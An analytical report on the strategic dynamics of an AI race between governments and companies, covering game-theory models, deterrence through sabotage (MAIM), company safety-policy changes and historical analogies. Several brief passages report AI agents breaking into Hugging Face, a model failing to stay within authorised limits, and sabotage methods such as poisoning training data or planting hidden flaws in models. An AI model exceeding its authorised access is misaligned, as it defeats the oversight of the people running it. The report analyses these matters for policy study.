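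If the prize is large and close, and careless players move one and a half times as fast as careful ones, the winnings arrive 50 percent faster when everyone is careless. That makes up for the risk of a setback as long as the risk is below 33 percent. Above that, everyone would do better if all were careful. But a careless player takes the whole prize from a careful one, so carelessness still spreads when the risk is below 78 percent. Regulation would help when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range below 33 percent the "innovation zone" and think regulation could do harm there.

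A one percent risk is deep inside that zone, and would be even if carelessness made players only 2 percent faster. This is because players who suffer a setback lose only their winnings. Han and colleagues get the same result when the setback also hits other players, but losing a prize is still much less serious than ruin. So their advice, which makes sense for a product that might fail, doesn't justify a one percent risk of catastrophe.

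### When the most optimistic government decides

The risk can rise even if nobody skimps on safety or wants to beat anyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who all want what is best for everyone but judge for themselves what that is. If any of them can act alone, whether someone acts depends on the judgment of the most optimistic one.

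Suppose five governments are able to deploy a system, and deploying it would be a mistake. Each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging the risk acceptable. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, which leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one deploys. With twenty governments, that chance is 88 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winning bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. For the same reason, a government that goes ahead has probably underestimated the risk. If each of five governments typically misjudges the risk by a factor of three in either direction, the lowest of their estimates will typically be three to four times too low. When the most optimistic government says one percent, a better guess would be three or four percent. Tan uses "unilateralist's curse" to mean the extra value a government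 sees in being the safer party, but the original version doesn't require a race or distrust of rivals.

The 41 percent figure applies if the governments err independently. If all five relied on the same analysis, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken deployment would stay at 10 percent. If half of each government's 10 percent came from an error common to all of them, the chance would be about 28 percent. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, acknowledges that real agents' information is not independent.

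But actors who share evidence can still reach very different views because, as Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, estimates of rare disasters depend heavily on the models behind them. He thinks institutions usually keep the unilateralist's curse under control. For example, a researcher who is too optimistic about a new drug does little harm, because later trials exist to catch the mistake. He expects the curse to be most serious for extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI belongs in all three groups.

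### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position become less willing to act alone, and describe three ways to do so. The agents can share their data and reasoning before deciding. If they can't communicate, each can ask what its evidence would mean if it were the most optimistic of the group, and raise its standard for acting. Or they can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to an institution, a vote or one member of the group. The table shows how much different rules would help the five governments.

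| How the five governments decide | Chance of a mistaken deployment |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself | 41% |
| One government decides for all | 10% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% |
| They average their estimates and act on the result | 0.2% |

The last two figures assume that errors are independent, and the last also assumes that they follow a bell curve. Under those conditions, five opinions that are dangerous when any one government may act alone become very reliable when the governments combine them. If the five can't communicate, each would have to cut its own chance of error from 10 to about 2 percent to bring the chance that at least one errs down to 10 percent. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that the curse does not affect every kind of agent, and an agent that allows for it in this way is less exposed.

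In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

There is also a case against conformity. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their principle. Much progress came from people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. More importantly, people can usually recover from a dissenter's mistake, but they could not recover from the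 ruin at stake here.

All three remedies assume that the agents want the same thing. But each government in a race also wants to win, so one that lost a vote might deploy anyway. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a country that wants to vote on a project but intends to go ahead whatever the result. National laws don't solve this problem, because the country with the most favourable view of the project is also the most likely to allow it. Giving every government a veto would create the opposite problem, because any one of them could wrongly block a good agreement. If each of five governments had an independent 10 percent chance of doing so, the agreement would have a 41 percent chance of failing.

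### Repeating a one-percent gamble

A government that deploys one system will probably want to deploy its successor, and its rival will want to do the same. If each deployment has an independent one percent chance of ruin, the chance of ruin after n deployments is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 9.6 percent after ten deployments and 39.5 percent after fifty. One of Charles Jones's planners would accept a one-time risk of at most 4.9 percent in return for rapid growth, and five deployments at one percent each would reach that limit.

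The total risk also depends on whether deployments fail independently, and they may share a cause of failure. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the usual training method has a hidden flaw. If it does, each deployment has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, every deployment is safe. The first deployment still carries a one percent risk, but the total risk across all deployments can never exceed 10 percent.

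| Number of deployments | Chance of ruin if the risks are independent | Chance of ruin if they depend on one possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 9.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.0% |

In the second case, each safe deployment is also evidence that the method is sound. After ten safe deployments, the chance that the method is flawed falls from 10 to 3.7 percent, and the risk from the eleventh is only about 0.4 percent. This reasoning works only if the later systems resemble the earlier ones. A much more capable system might fail in ways that its predecessors could not, and their safe record would then be weak evidence of its safety.

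The total risk also depends on what developers learn between deployments. If they halved the risk each time, starting from 1 percent, the total would stay below 2 percent however many systems they deployed. A race leaves them less time to learn. If competition pushed the risk of each deployment up to 2 percent, the total risk from ten deployments would be 18 percent.

The total risk from a single deployment can also exceed one percent if an adviser's one percent estimate covers only loss of control, because *Against racing to AGI* describes other dangers too. A system with a one percent risk from each of four independent dangers would have a total risk of about 3.9 percent. The dangers may not be independent, however. People who learned that an AI was unlikely to escape control might become more willing to misuse it, so one risk would rise as the other fell.

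### Company policies that depend on rivals

The conduct of AI companies gives some evidence of whether competition weakens precautions. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy linked levels of capability to required safeguards, and that the company had committed to pausing.

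Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which was still in the version that took effect in July. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that, under the new policy, the company would not stop developing a model it classified as dangerous if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's reasoning that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

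This is close to the reasoning in Tan's model, in which holding back achieves little if a rival will go ahead anyway. The new policy also resembles a strategy in Han and colleagues' model, in which players are careful until a rival is not. If companies tend to underestimate how careful their rivals are, this strategy lowers everyone's standards.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic had let people think its promise was firmer. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi replies that people had relied on the promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. In a trust game this does harm, because others have less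 reason to wait if they expect a company to break its word.

The change shows that competition can weaken the promises of even a company known for caution, but not that Anthropic then released a more dangerous model than it would have under the old policy.

### Were the pauses of 2026 costly?

Companies also slowed down in 2026, which a simple model of a race would not predict. In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its latest models' training, Axios reported. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The Associated Press reported a broader pause in September, which OpenAI said it would end only when confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably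 stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic followed in November. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Earlier that month, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. This timing may have made the pause more expensive, since investors might dislike a delay in new products, though they might dislike a serious accident even more.

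A pause is evidence against the models only if the company gave up something that mattered in the race. A company with a lead of several months may lose very little by pausing for two weeks, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a leader with a large enough lead takes full precautions. OpenAI had also begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September, so its main product was still on sale when it shelved an update. If Anthropic kept using its unreleased models for research, it gave up sales but perhaps little progress towards more powerful systems.

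OpenAI's September pause is better evidence of restraint, because it affected training as well as sales. It fits a trust game better than a prisoner's dilemma, especially since leaders of several companies were publicly calling for a slowdown that month. But the pause also followed incidents that could have brought lawsuits, regulation or the loss of customers. A company might stop for those reasons even if it ignored the risk of a global catastrophe.

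Neither company has published an estimate of what its pauses cost. More convincing evidence would be a company that kept a finished system out of use for months, even internally, while a rival deployed a comparable one and took its customers. A government in the same position might still decide differently, because it would fear losing a war as well as a market.

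## Does the threat of war restrain deployment or hasten it?

Fear of war gives a government reasons both to hold back and to hurry. During the Cold War, fear of a ruinous war discouraged both superpowers from striking first, and some strategists hope that a similar fear could restrain a race to superintelligence. That would depend on how safe a government would be if it waited.

### Why nuclear deterrence rewards waiting

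Tan puts his contrast between the race and a nuclear standoff into a formula for a first strike. Here I is the cost of the strike, V is the gain from disarming the enemy, and D is the damage from retaliation. Let f be the chance that the strike leaves the enemy able to retaliate. The attacker then needs a gain of at least:

(I + fD) / (1 − f)

For comparison, the preemption threshold in the race to deploy, if the loser gets no share, is:

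I / (1 − p)

The table shows both thresholds in units of I.

| Chance of disaster (f or p) | First strike, D = 100 | First strike, D = 1,000 | Race to deploy, any D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.02 | 11.1 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 102 | 1,002 | 2 |
| 90% | 910 | 9,010 | 10 |

The nuclear formula has the same form as Tan's survival threshold, but a government that doesn't strike keeps the peace, whereas one that doesn't deploy still faces its rival's risk. Nuclear powers also work hard to keep f close to one by putting weapons on submarines and mobile launchers, so that enough would survive to retaliate.

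Tan's nuclear formula assumes that the enemy will not strike if left alone. A government that expected an attack within hours would gain much less by waiting, and its position would be closer to that in Tan's race. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon writes that mutual fear of attack is a more likely cause of a first strike than a planned attempt to disarm an enemy. He has in mind the fear that arises in an intense crisis, such as the one over Cuba in 1962, or at the start of a war.

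### Why a state in decline might attack

Waiting also becomes less attractive when the balance of power is changing. In 1995 Fearon explained how such a change can lead rational governments to war even if some bargain would leave both better off. He called this a commitment problem.

Suppose two states, A and B, have a dispute over something worth 100, and A will soon deploy a superintelligent system. Today B has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would suffer damage worth 10. By fighting, B can expect 50 and A can expect 30, so both would prefer any deal that gives B between 50 and 70. Once A has deployed, B's chance of winning will be only 20 percent. A could then expect 70 from a war and would concede no more than 30. B therefore does better to fight now and expect 50 than to wait and get at most 30.

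A would willingly promise B 55 permanently, because it would keep 45 instead of the 30 it expects from a war today. But B knows that A could get at least 70 by breaking the promise after deploying. B attacks in this example because the shift in power, worth 40, is larger than the 20 that the two sides together would lose by fighting. If B's chance of winning were going to fall only to 45 percent, A would still be willing to concede up to 55 after deploying, and peace could hold. A could also secure peace with irreversible concessions today, if it had enough to offer.

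The commitment problem would be severe if superintelligence brought a decisive advantage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an article by Oscar Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, discusses whether the United States could promise not to overthrow the Chinese government after winning the race to superintelligence. Such a promise would be hard to believe, because international pressure would no longer work on a country that dominated all others. The United States could build the promise into its AI's rules, so that the AI refused to help overthrow foreign governments and blocked attempts to build another AI that would. Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a constraint. He also notes that even a dominant United States might leave China alone, because the harm from a confrontation could outweigh the benefit.

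In a full war between nuclear powers, losses would far exceed 20. If each side would lose 500, no shift in power over a stake of 100 would justify starting one deliberately. But B might try a limited attack on A's data centres. Suppose B would lose 5 in the attack and certainly prevent the 40-point loss, but would risk nuclear war. B would gain on average as long as the chance of nuclear war was below 7 percent. If the attack had only an even chance of preventing the loss, the limit would be 3 percent.

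Katzke and Futerman worry that a rival might believe it could keep a limited strike from growing into a larger war, and that the availability of cyberattacks and conventional weapons might make it more willing to strike. They see only three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of war: its rivals don't understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or the rivals think they can still win. The third would make war less likely but would also mean a close race.

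In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what would tempt a state to attack. According to a version of their study called *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. The newsletter Import AI points out that advisers who convince leaders that AI will be enormously powerful may make them take its dangers seriously but may also make an attack more likely.

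### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes preventing an AI race through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state's survival is threatened if its rival builds superintelligence alone. The rival could lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and may then be strong enough to dominate everyone else. They therefore expect the threatened state to act before the project succeeds. They also think that sabotage is much easier than defence, and that states are therefore already in something like this standoff.

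The proposed response starts with espionage to find out what the rival is building. Covert sabotage comes next. For example, an insider might tamper with training data, or hackers might quietly degrade a model as it trains. If that fails, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply of data centres, and then strike the data centres themselves. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

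Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could escape these threats by hardening its facilities. Underground data centres would be very expensive and take years longer to build, giving rivals time to sabotage them during construction. Building underground also offers no protection against hackers or disloyal staff. To make the standoff more stable, they recommend placing data centres far from cities, agreeing on which AI projects are acceptable, and developing better cyberattacks so that nobody needs to use missiles.

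A small change to Tan's model shows how sabotage could reduce the gain from racing. The numbers are illustrative and come from neither paper. Suppose the follower can attack as soon as the leader begins to deploy, and has a 50 percent chance of stopping the system before it can win or cause ruin. Being stopped costs the leader 10 times its investment, and attacking costs the follower nothing. With a one percent risk of ruin, leading is better than following only if the prize is more than about 12 times the leader's investment, compared with 1.01 times without sabotage.

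If the follower loses 4 by attacking, perhaps because of the risk of retaliation, the threshold falls to about 4. A government has more reason to lead when following means having to start a fight. The size of the catastrophe, D, still cancels out of this comparison, but it affects whether the follower would carry out its threat. Sabotage halves the follower's expected loss from ruin. When D is 1,000, that is a reduction of 5, which is more than the follower loses by attacking. When D is 100, the reduction is only 0.5, so the follower would not attack unless it also had a lot to lose from the leader's safe victory.

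MAIM therefore works only if a rival can detect the project in time, can stop it, and would rather risk a war than let it continue. Delaney reviews the arguments for and against MAIM, drawing on critics at RAND and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and on a reply by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. He assumes that the United States is in the lead and that China threatens sabotage. He also separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should, which critics had often confused.

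### Would a rival know when to act?

A state can't sabotage a project in time if it doesn't know how far the project has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Delaney is more optimistic about espionage, because he expects China to watch American AI closely and doubts that American companies can keep its spies out. But even if those spies reported accurately on a training run, China's leaders could misjudge what the finished system could do. Many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, so their government might not react until it was too late.

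Deterrence works best when a lead in AI grows over months or a few years. If AI improved much faster, China might not notice in time. If it improved more slowly, China could keep up and would have no reason to attack.

Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND volume that the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives is more dangerous than AGI itself, because states may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Such a race could reduce the danger of war, but it would leave less time for safety work. Secrecy is also more likely than openness when each side fears attack.

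Even a well-informed rival would have to decide when to act. AI projects grow gradually, unlike a nuclear attack, which is a distinct event. One proposed red line is the point at which AI systems speed up AI research by themselves, but Delaney considers this fuzzy too. The United States could add computing power in steps that each seemed too small to justify an attack.

The defenders reply that a threat can work without a precise red line. NATO has never said exactly when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft that entered its airspace, and Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would fire. A state could also begin with small acts of sabotage, which would show its rival where the limits were and leave time to negotiate. This is a good answer to the complaint that red lines are vague, but it doesn't solve the problem of observation. NATO can see the aircraft on radar, while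 China might have to guess what was happening inside a data centre. A small act of sabotage might only persuade the United States to hide its work better.

### Would sabotage work, and would it stay limited?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, criticised MAIM soon after its publication. Mazarr later restated their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that a state that won the race before being attacked could prevent the attack. If a state can escape the threat by moving faster, the threat may encourage it to do so.

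A defender of deterrence could reply that an attacker doesn't have to destroy everything. The computing power for the largest training runs is still concentrated in relatively few places, which makes it easier to disrupt. China might also plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have done so, which might leave the United States unable to trust its own systems in a war. At the extreme, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could damage electronics across the country and set AI back by years. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during a wider conflict. Those attacks show that data centres can become targets in war, but they are weak evidence of whether a state would attack a nuclear power to stop an AI project.

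A successful attack might only delay the project. The United States could spread training across many sites or move it underground, which would make the next attack harder. But this would take time and money, and the delay might be enough for China to catch up.

Fear of escalation might stop a state that is losing the AI race from attacking its rival. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other, and an attack on American soil would be a radical step. But the threat of retaliation against only the attacker's AI projects might not be enough to deter it. Karl Mueller and his co-authors compare this to chess, where a losing player might gladly give up a rook to take the opponent's queen. The defender might have to threaten something worse, and the attacker might not believe the threat. Cyberattacks and sabotage would also be hard to punish if nobody could prove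 who was responsible. Russia might have even more reason than China to attack, because it has less chance of catching up.

Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he puts the chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage at 60 percent, and the chance that the United States would then back down at 60 percent as well. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance of the outcome that Hendrycks and colleagues predict.

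On the same numbers, there is a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. If even one in ten of those confrontations led to nuclear war, MAIM would carry a 1.7 percent risk of it. A government that believed deployment carried only a one percent risk of catastrophe might find that unacceptable, although a nuclear war might not be as bad as losing control of a superintelligent system. MAIM looks better if racing is much more dangerous, so its value depends heavily on p. Delaney thinks reasonable people could disagree about MAIM, depending on how bad they think nuclear war would be, how likely a hurried project is to stay under control, and how much they would mind sharing the future with China.

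### How fear of attack can hasten deployment

Delaney says that if the United States expected China to attack, and expected to back down afterwards, its best policy might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. A threat of sabotage deters projects that a rival can see, so it encourages secrecy as well as restraint.

Fear of attack can also make a government deploy when it would otherwise have waited. In the earlier trust game with D at 200, Government A gets 0 if both sides wait and −1.01 if it deploys alone, so it prefers to wait as long as it trusts B. Suppose A's system is ready but its data centres are vulnerable, and A would lose 10 if B attacked. If deploying would prevent that loss, A should deploy once it sees more than about a 10 percent chance of an attack. If the catastrophe would be worse, with D at 1,000, the chance would have to exceed 90 percent.

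Deployment might not protect A. A new system could take months to improve A's defences, and during that time B would have a stronger reason to strike. But a leader under pressure might overestimate how quickly the system would help. Rehman and colleagues fear that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Tan suggests that if the country that is behind learns that its rival is about to deploy, it might rush out its own unsafe system in self-defence instead of attacking. Monitoring a rival's progress, which he expects to have a calming effect earlier in a race, could then cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent.

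Some measures that protect an AI project from attack make it more threatening to others. Dispersing computers, burying them and improving cybersecurity reduce the damage a rival can do, but they also make it harder for the rival to see what is happening and to stop a dangerous project with limited force. Delaney says that people who prefer MAIM to an unrestrained American race should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI companies, so that rivals can see the companies' projects and disable them without missiles. However, weak security could also let criminals or terrorists steal a powerful model.

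The same conflict affects where to build data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote places, because an attack there would kill fewer people and so be less likely to start a war. Mueller, discussing how to deter attacks, mentions the opposite tactic. A state could put its facilities near civilians, so that a rival would hesitate to strike for fear of retaliation. Each arrangement could prevent some attacks and make others worse.

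### Would superintelligence cancel nuclear deterrence?

Much of the fear on both sides comes from the belief that superintelligence would let its owner defeat a nuclear power safely. Fearon thinks this is unlikely. To escape retaliation, a state would need to either destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching its cities.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and because no state could test the whole operation beforehand, even a superintelligent planner could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could make the strike harder by using decoys or moving its weapons at random. A cyberattack might temporarily disable the defender's command system, but the attacker would still have to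 destroy the weapons before the system recovered. Nuclear states can also isolate these systems more strictly from outside networks.

Missile defence faces similar problems. An enemy could use missiles that change course unpredictably, overwhelm the defence with decoys, or smuggle small bombs into the country in advance. Fearon cites Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, as an existing attempt to evade American missile defences. He grants that these countermeasures would fail against an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, but such an AI would threaten its owner's government too.

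If nuclear deterrence survives, a large lead in AI may bring less power than either side expects. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea and a much larger economy, but it can't safely invade the country or force it to give up its weapons. Fearon says conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions than wrestling matches. The side that cares more about the outcome can bid higher by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, even if it is much weaker.

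This argument could make restraint much easier. In the earlier trust game with D at 1,000, a government needed 98 percent trust if it thought defeat as bad as ruin, but 9.9 percent if it thought defeat only as bad as victory would be good. Fearon's argument moves governments towards the lower figure because it suggests that the loser of the race would keep its independence. It also lowers the value of winning. But it weakens MAIM, because a state that expects to survive its rival's success has less reason to risk a war to prevent it.

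Fearon writes about the danger from a rival that controls its system. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that act against everyone, so his argument gives no reason to think the one percent risk is smaller. He also expects AGI to help some conventional attacks, and suggests that China might use better targeting against American forces in a war over Taiwan. If advances in AI did make nuclear weapons more vulnerable, states would try to restore their ability to retaliate, and some of the ways they did so could be dangerous. For example, a missile that needed no instructions after launch would be safe from hackers but impossible to recall.

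### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Mazarr thinks MAIM is based on a misunderstanding of what kept the peace in the Cold War. Each side refrained from attacking because the other could survive a first strike and retaliate. Under MAIM, both sides would instead have to keep threatening to strike first. He proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium, in which states try to make such attacks pointless.

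Under this plan, the United States and China would publicly promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and could work together on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would gather better intelligence on Chinese progress and on AI accidents, and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would protect its AI industry and the rest of society by spreading out and hardening data centres, securing infrastructure, and preparing to recover from attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends resilience and preparation for an enemy's new AI weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

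Mazarr's plan depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. No country would then gain control over the others at a single moment, and a preventive attack would achieve little. He sees no sign so far that either government expects such a moment, and says most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing the competition as gradual. But he admits that a sudden breakthrough could change their minds.

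He also acknowledges that promises alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. Fearon's commitment problem explains why. A state finds it hardest to keep a promise not to attack when it thinks it is about to fall behind for good, which is when its rival most needs the promise. Resilience helps because it doesn't depend on either country keeping its promises. If an attack on A's data centres would probably fail, B has less reason to launch one, and A has less reason to deploy early for fear of it.

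Resilience also weakens the one restraint that MAIM offers. In the modified version of Tan's model, where the attacker lost nothing through sabotage, a 50 percent chance of being stopped meant that the leader needed a prize of about 12. If better defences cut that chance to 10 percent, a prize of about 2.2 would be enough. Protecting AI projects would make war less likely but would leave a government freer to accept the one percent risk, unless something else reduced the reward for deploying first.

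## Do governments in fact reason this way?

No government has yet had to decide whether to deploy a superintelligent system, so nobody can test the models directly. But people have weighed small risks of global catastrophe before, officials have rehearsed AI crises in exercises, and the United States and China both have AI policies that fit some of the models' assumptions better than others. If leaders reason as the models suppose, they should make some estimate of the risk, compare it with the harm of coming second, and care a lot about whether their rival will go ahead.

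### The atmosphere in 1945

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered physicists in Berkeley to study the design of an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the heat of the explosion might start a runaway fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Oppenheimer still thought the risk serious enough to travel to Michigan and tell Arthur Compton, who directed a large part of the bomb project.

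Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report, dated a year after the Trinity test of July 1945. They compared the energy that burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation. The losses were larger at every temperature, but only by a factor of about 1.6 on their most pessimistic assumptions. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the fire to spread, but wanted further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI similarly concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, and it called for more research but released the model.

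The physicists had calculated a balance of energy, not a probability. The famous figure of three in a million comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a magazine article in 1959. In her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been higher than that, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Bethe rejected the figure and insisted that the reaction was impossible. Compton's 1956 memoir gives no number but describes a stricter standard. He and Oppenheimer agreed that nobody should build the bomb without a firm conclusion that it could not ignite the air or the sea. Compton wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending the human race.

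Compton's position was the opposite of "Better dead than Red", even though he believed he was racing Hitler. If he did set a limit of three in a million, it was more than 3,000 times stricter than one percent. A decision-maker with no rival would choose that limit only if ruin were more than 300,000 times as bad as success was good.

It is less clear that the government reasoned this way, because few people outside the project seem to have known about the question. Robert Serber, another of the Berkeley physicists, complained years later that Compton had let the question get into a document that went to Washington, where officials kept rediscovering it. There is no known record of anyone asking Roosevelt or Truman to accept the risk. Since the calculations were reassuring, nobody had to choose between giving up the bomb and running a serious risk of catastrophe. Compton's standard may only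 reflect how he remembered the decision fourteen years later, or how he wished to remember it.

The project's response to news about its rival doesn't fit the models well. The United States started the project for fear of a German bomb, but by late 1944 Allied intelligence had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for that reason. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and the test took place more than two months after Germany surrendered. The United States was still at war with Japan, so it still had a reason to want the bomb. Even so, a government that has built a large programme out of fear may find other reasons to finish it when the fear is gone.

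### Kennedy's odds in the Cuban missile crisis

President Kennedy appears to have accepted a far higher risk in October 1962, when he set out to force Soviet missiles out of Cuba. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) repeats his estimate of a "1 in 3 to even" chance that the standoff would end in nuclear war. The figure comes from a 1965 biography by his adviser Theodore Sorensen, who recalled Kennedy giving it after the crisis as the odds that the Soviet Union would go all the way to war. It is therefore poor evidence that Kennedy used a number when he made the decision.

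Suppose Kennedy did accept a one-in-three chance of war. He probably believed that leaving the missiles in place was dangerous too. If doing nothing had been safe, taking that chance would have made sense only if war were less than twice as bad as success was good, and it is hard to believe he thought so. Suppose, for illustration, that he put the chance of war at 30 percent if he did nothing. Confronting the Soviet Union would then have added only about three percentage points. This is the same reasoning as Tan's cancellation effect, in which a danger that exists whatever a government does doesn't affect its choice.

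Kennedy also worked to reduce the risk. He chose a naval blockade over the air strike that many of his advisers first favoured, and he secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The danger in 1962 came from another government that was just as frightened and could accept a bargain. A government that had deployed an unsafe AI system might have nobody to bargain with. So the crisis is good evidence that leaders will run a large risk of disaster to avoid a strategic defeat, but poor evidence of how they would treat a risk they couldn't reduce after acting.

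### Restraint among biologists

The pause in recombinant DNA research in 1974 and 1975 is the standard example of people stopping work because of an uncertain danger. Paul Berg and ten other scientists called for it in an open letter in July 1974. They had no estimate of the risk, but they feared that bacteria carrying new genes, such as genes for antibiotic resistance, might escape from a laboratory and spread. Although the field was highly competitive and Nobel Prizes were at stake, researchers kept to the pause for the seven months until the Asilomar conference. Under the guidelines that followed, the more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more strictly a laboratory had to contain it. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants.

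The biologists were in something like a trust game, since most of them were willing to wait if the others did. They also knew one another, published their work openly and depended on a few funders who could punish anyone who didn't wait. No government believed its survival depended on being first.

Asilomar shows that competing scientists can hold back, but the Soviet government saw a decisive military use for the same science and went ahead in secret. In the same years, it was setting up Biopreparat, an organisation that went on to use genetic engineering to develop biological weapons, even though the government had signed the treaty banning them in 1972.

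### Exercises with officials and experts

American officials have rehearsed this choice. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he began holding meetings in the White House Situation Room to plan for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from agencies including the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce tried to predict what the United States and China would do, and played out each side's moves against the other's. The details are classified, and Sullivan won't disclose how the exercises ended.

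RAND runs the largest public series of games, "Day After AGI". In each session, participants play the president's senior security advisers, hear about a crisis and recommend what the president should do. Rich Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours in about a year. Each session lasts two hours, so the average is about 13 players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the centre has run hundreds of simulations.

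The scenario closest to the choice in this report is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. The players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months, then learn that a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and wants the government's help (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*).

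Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or hindering China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Players who thought that AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing normal government procedures. Many of the arguments were about facts, such as whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company's claim was true, and the players wanted the government to be able to find out quickly.

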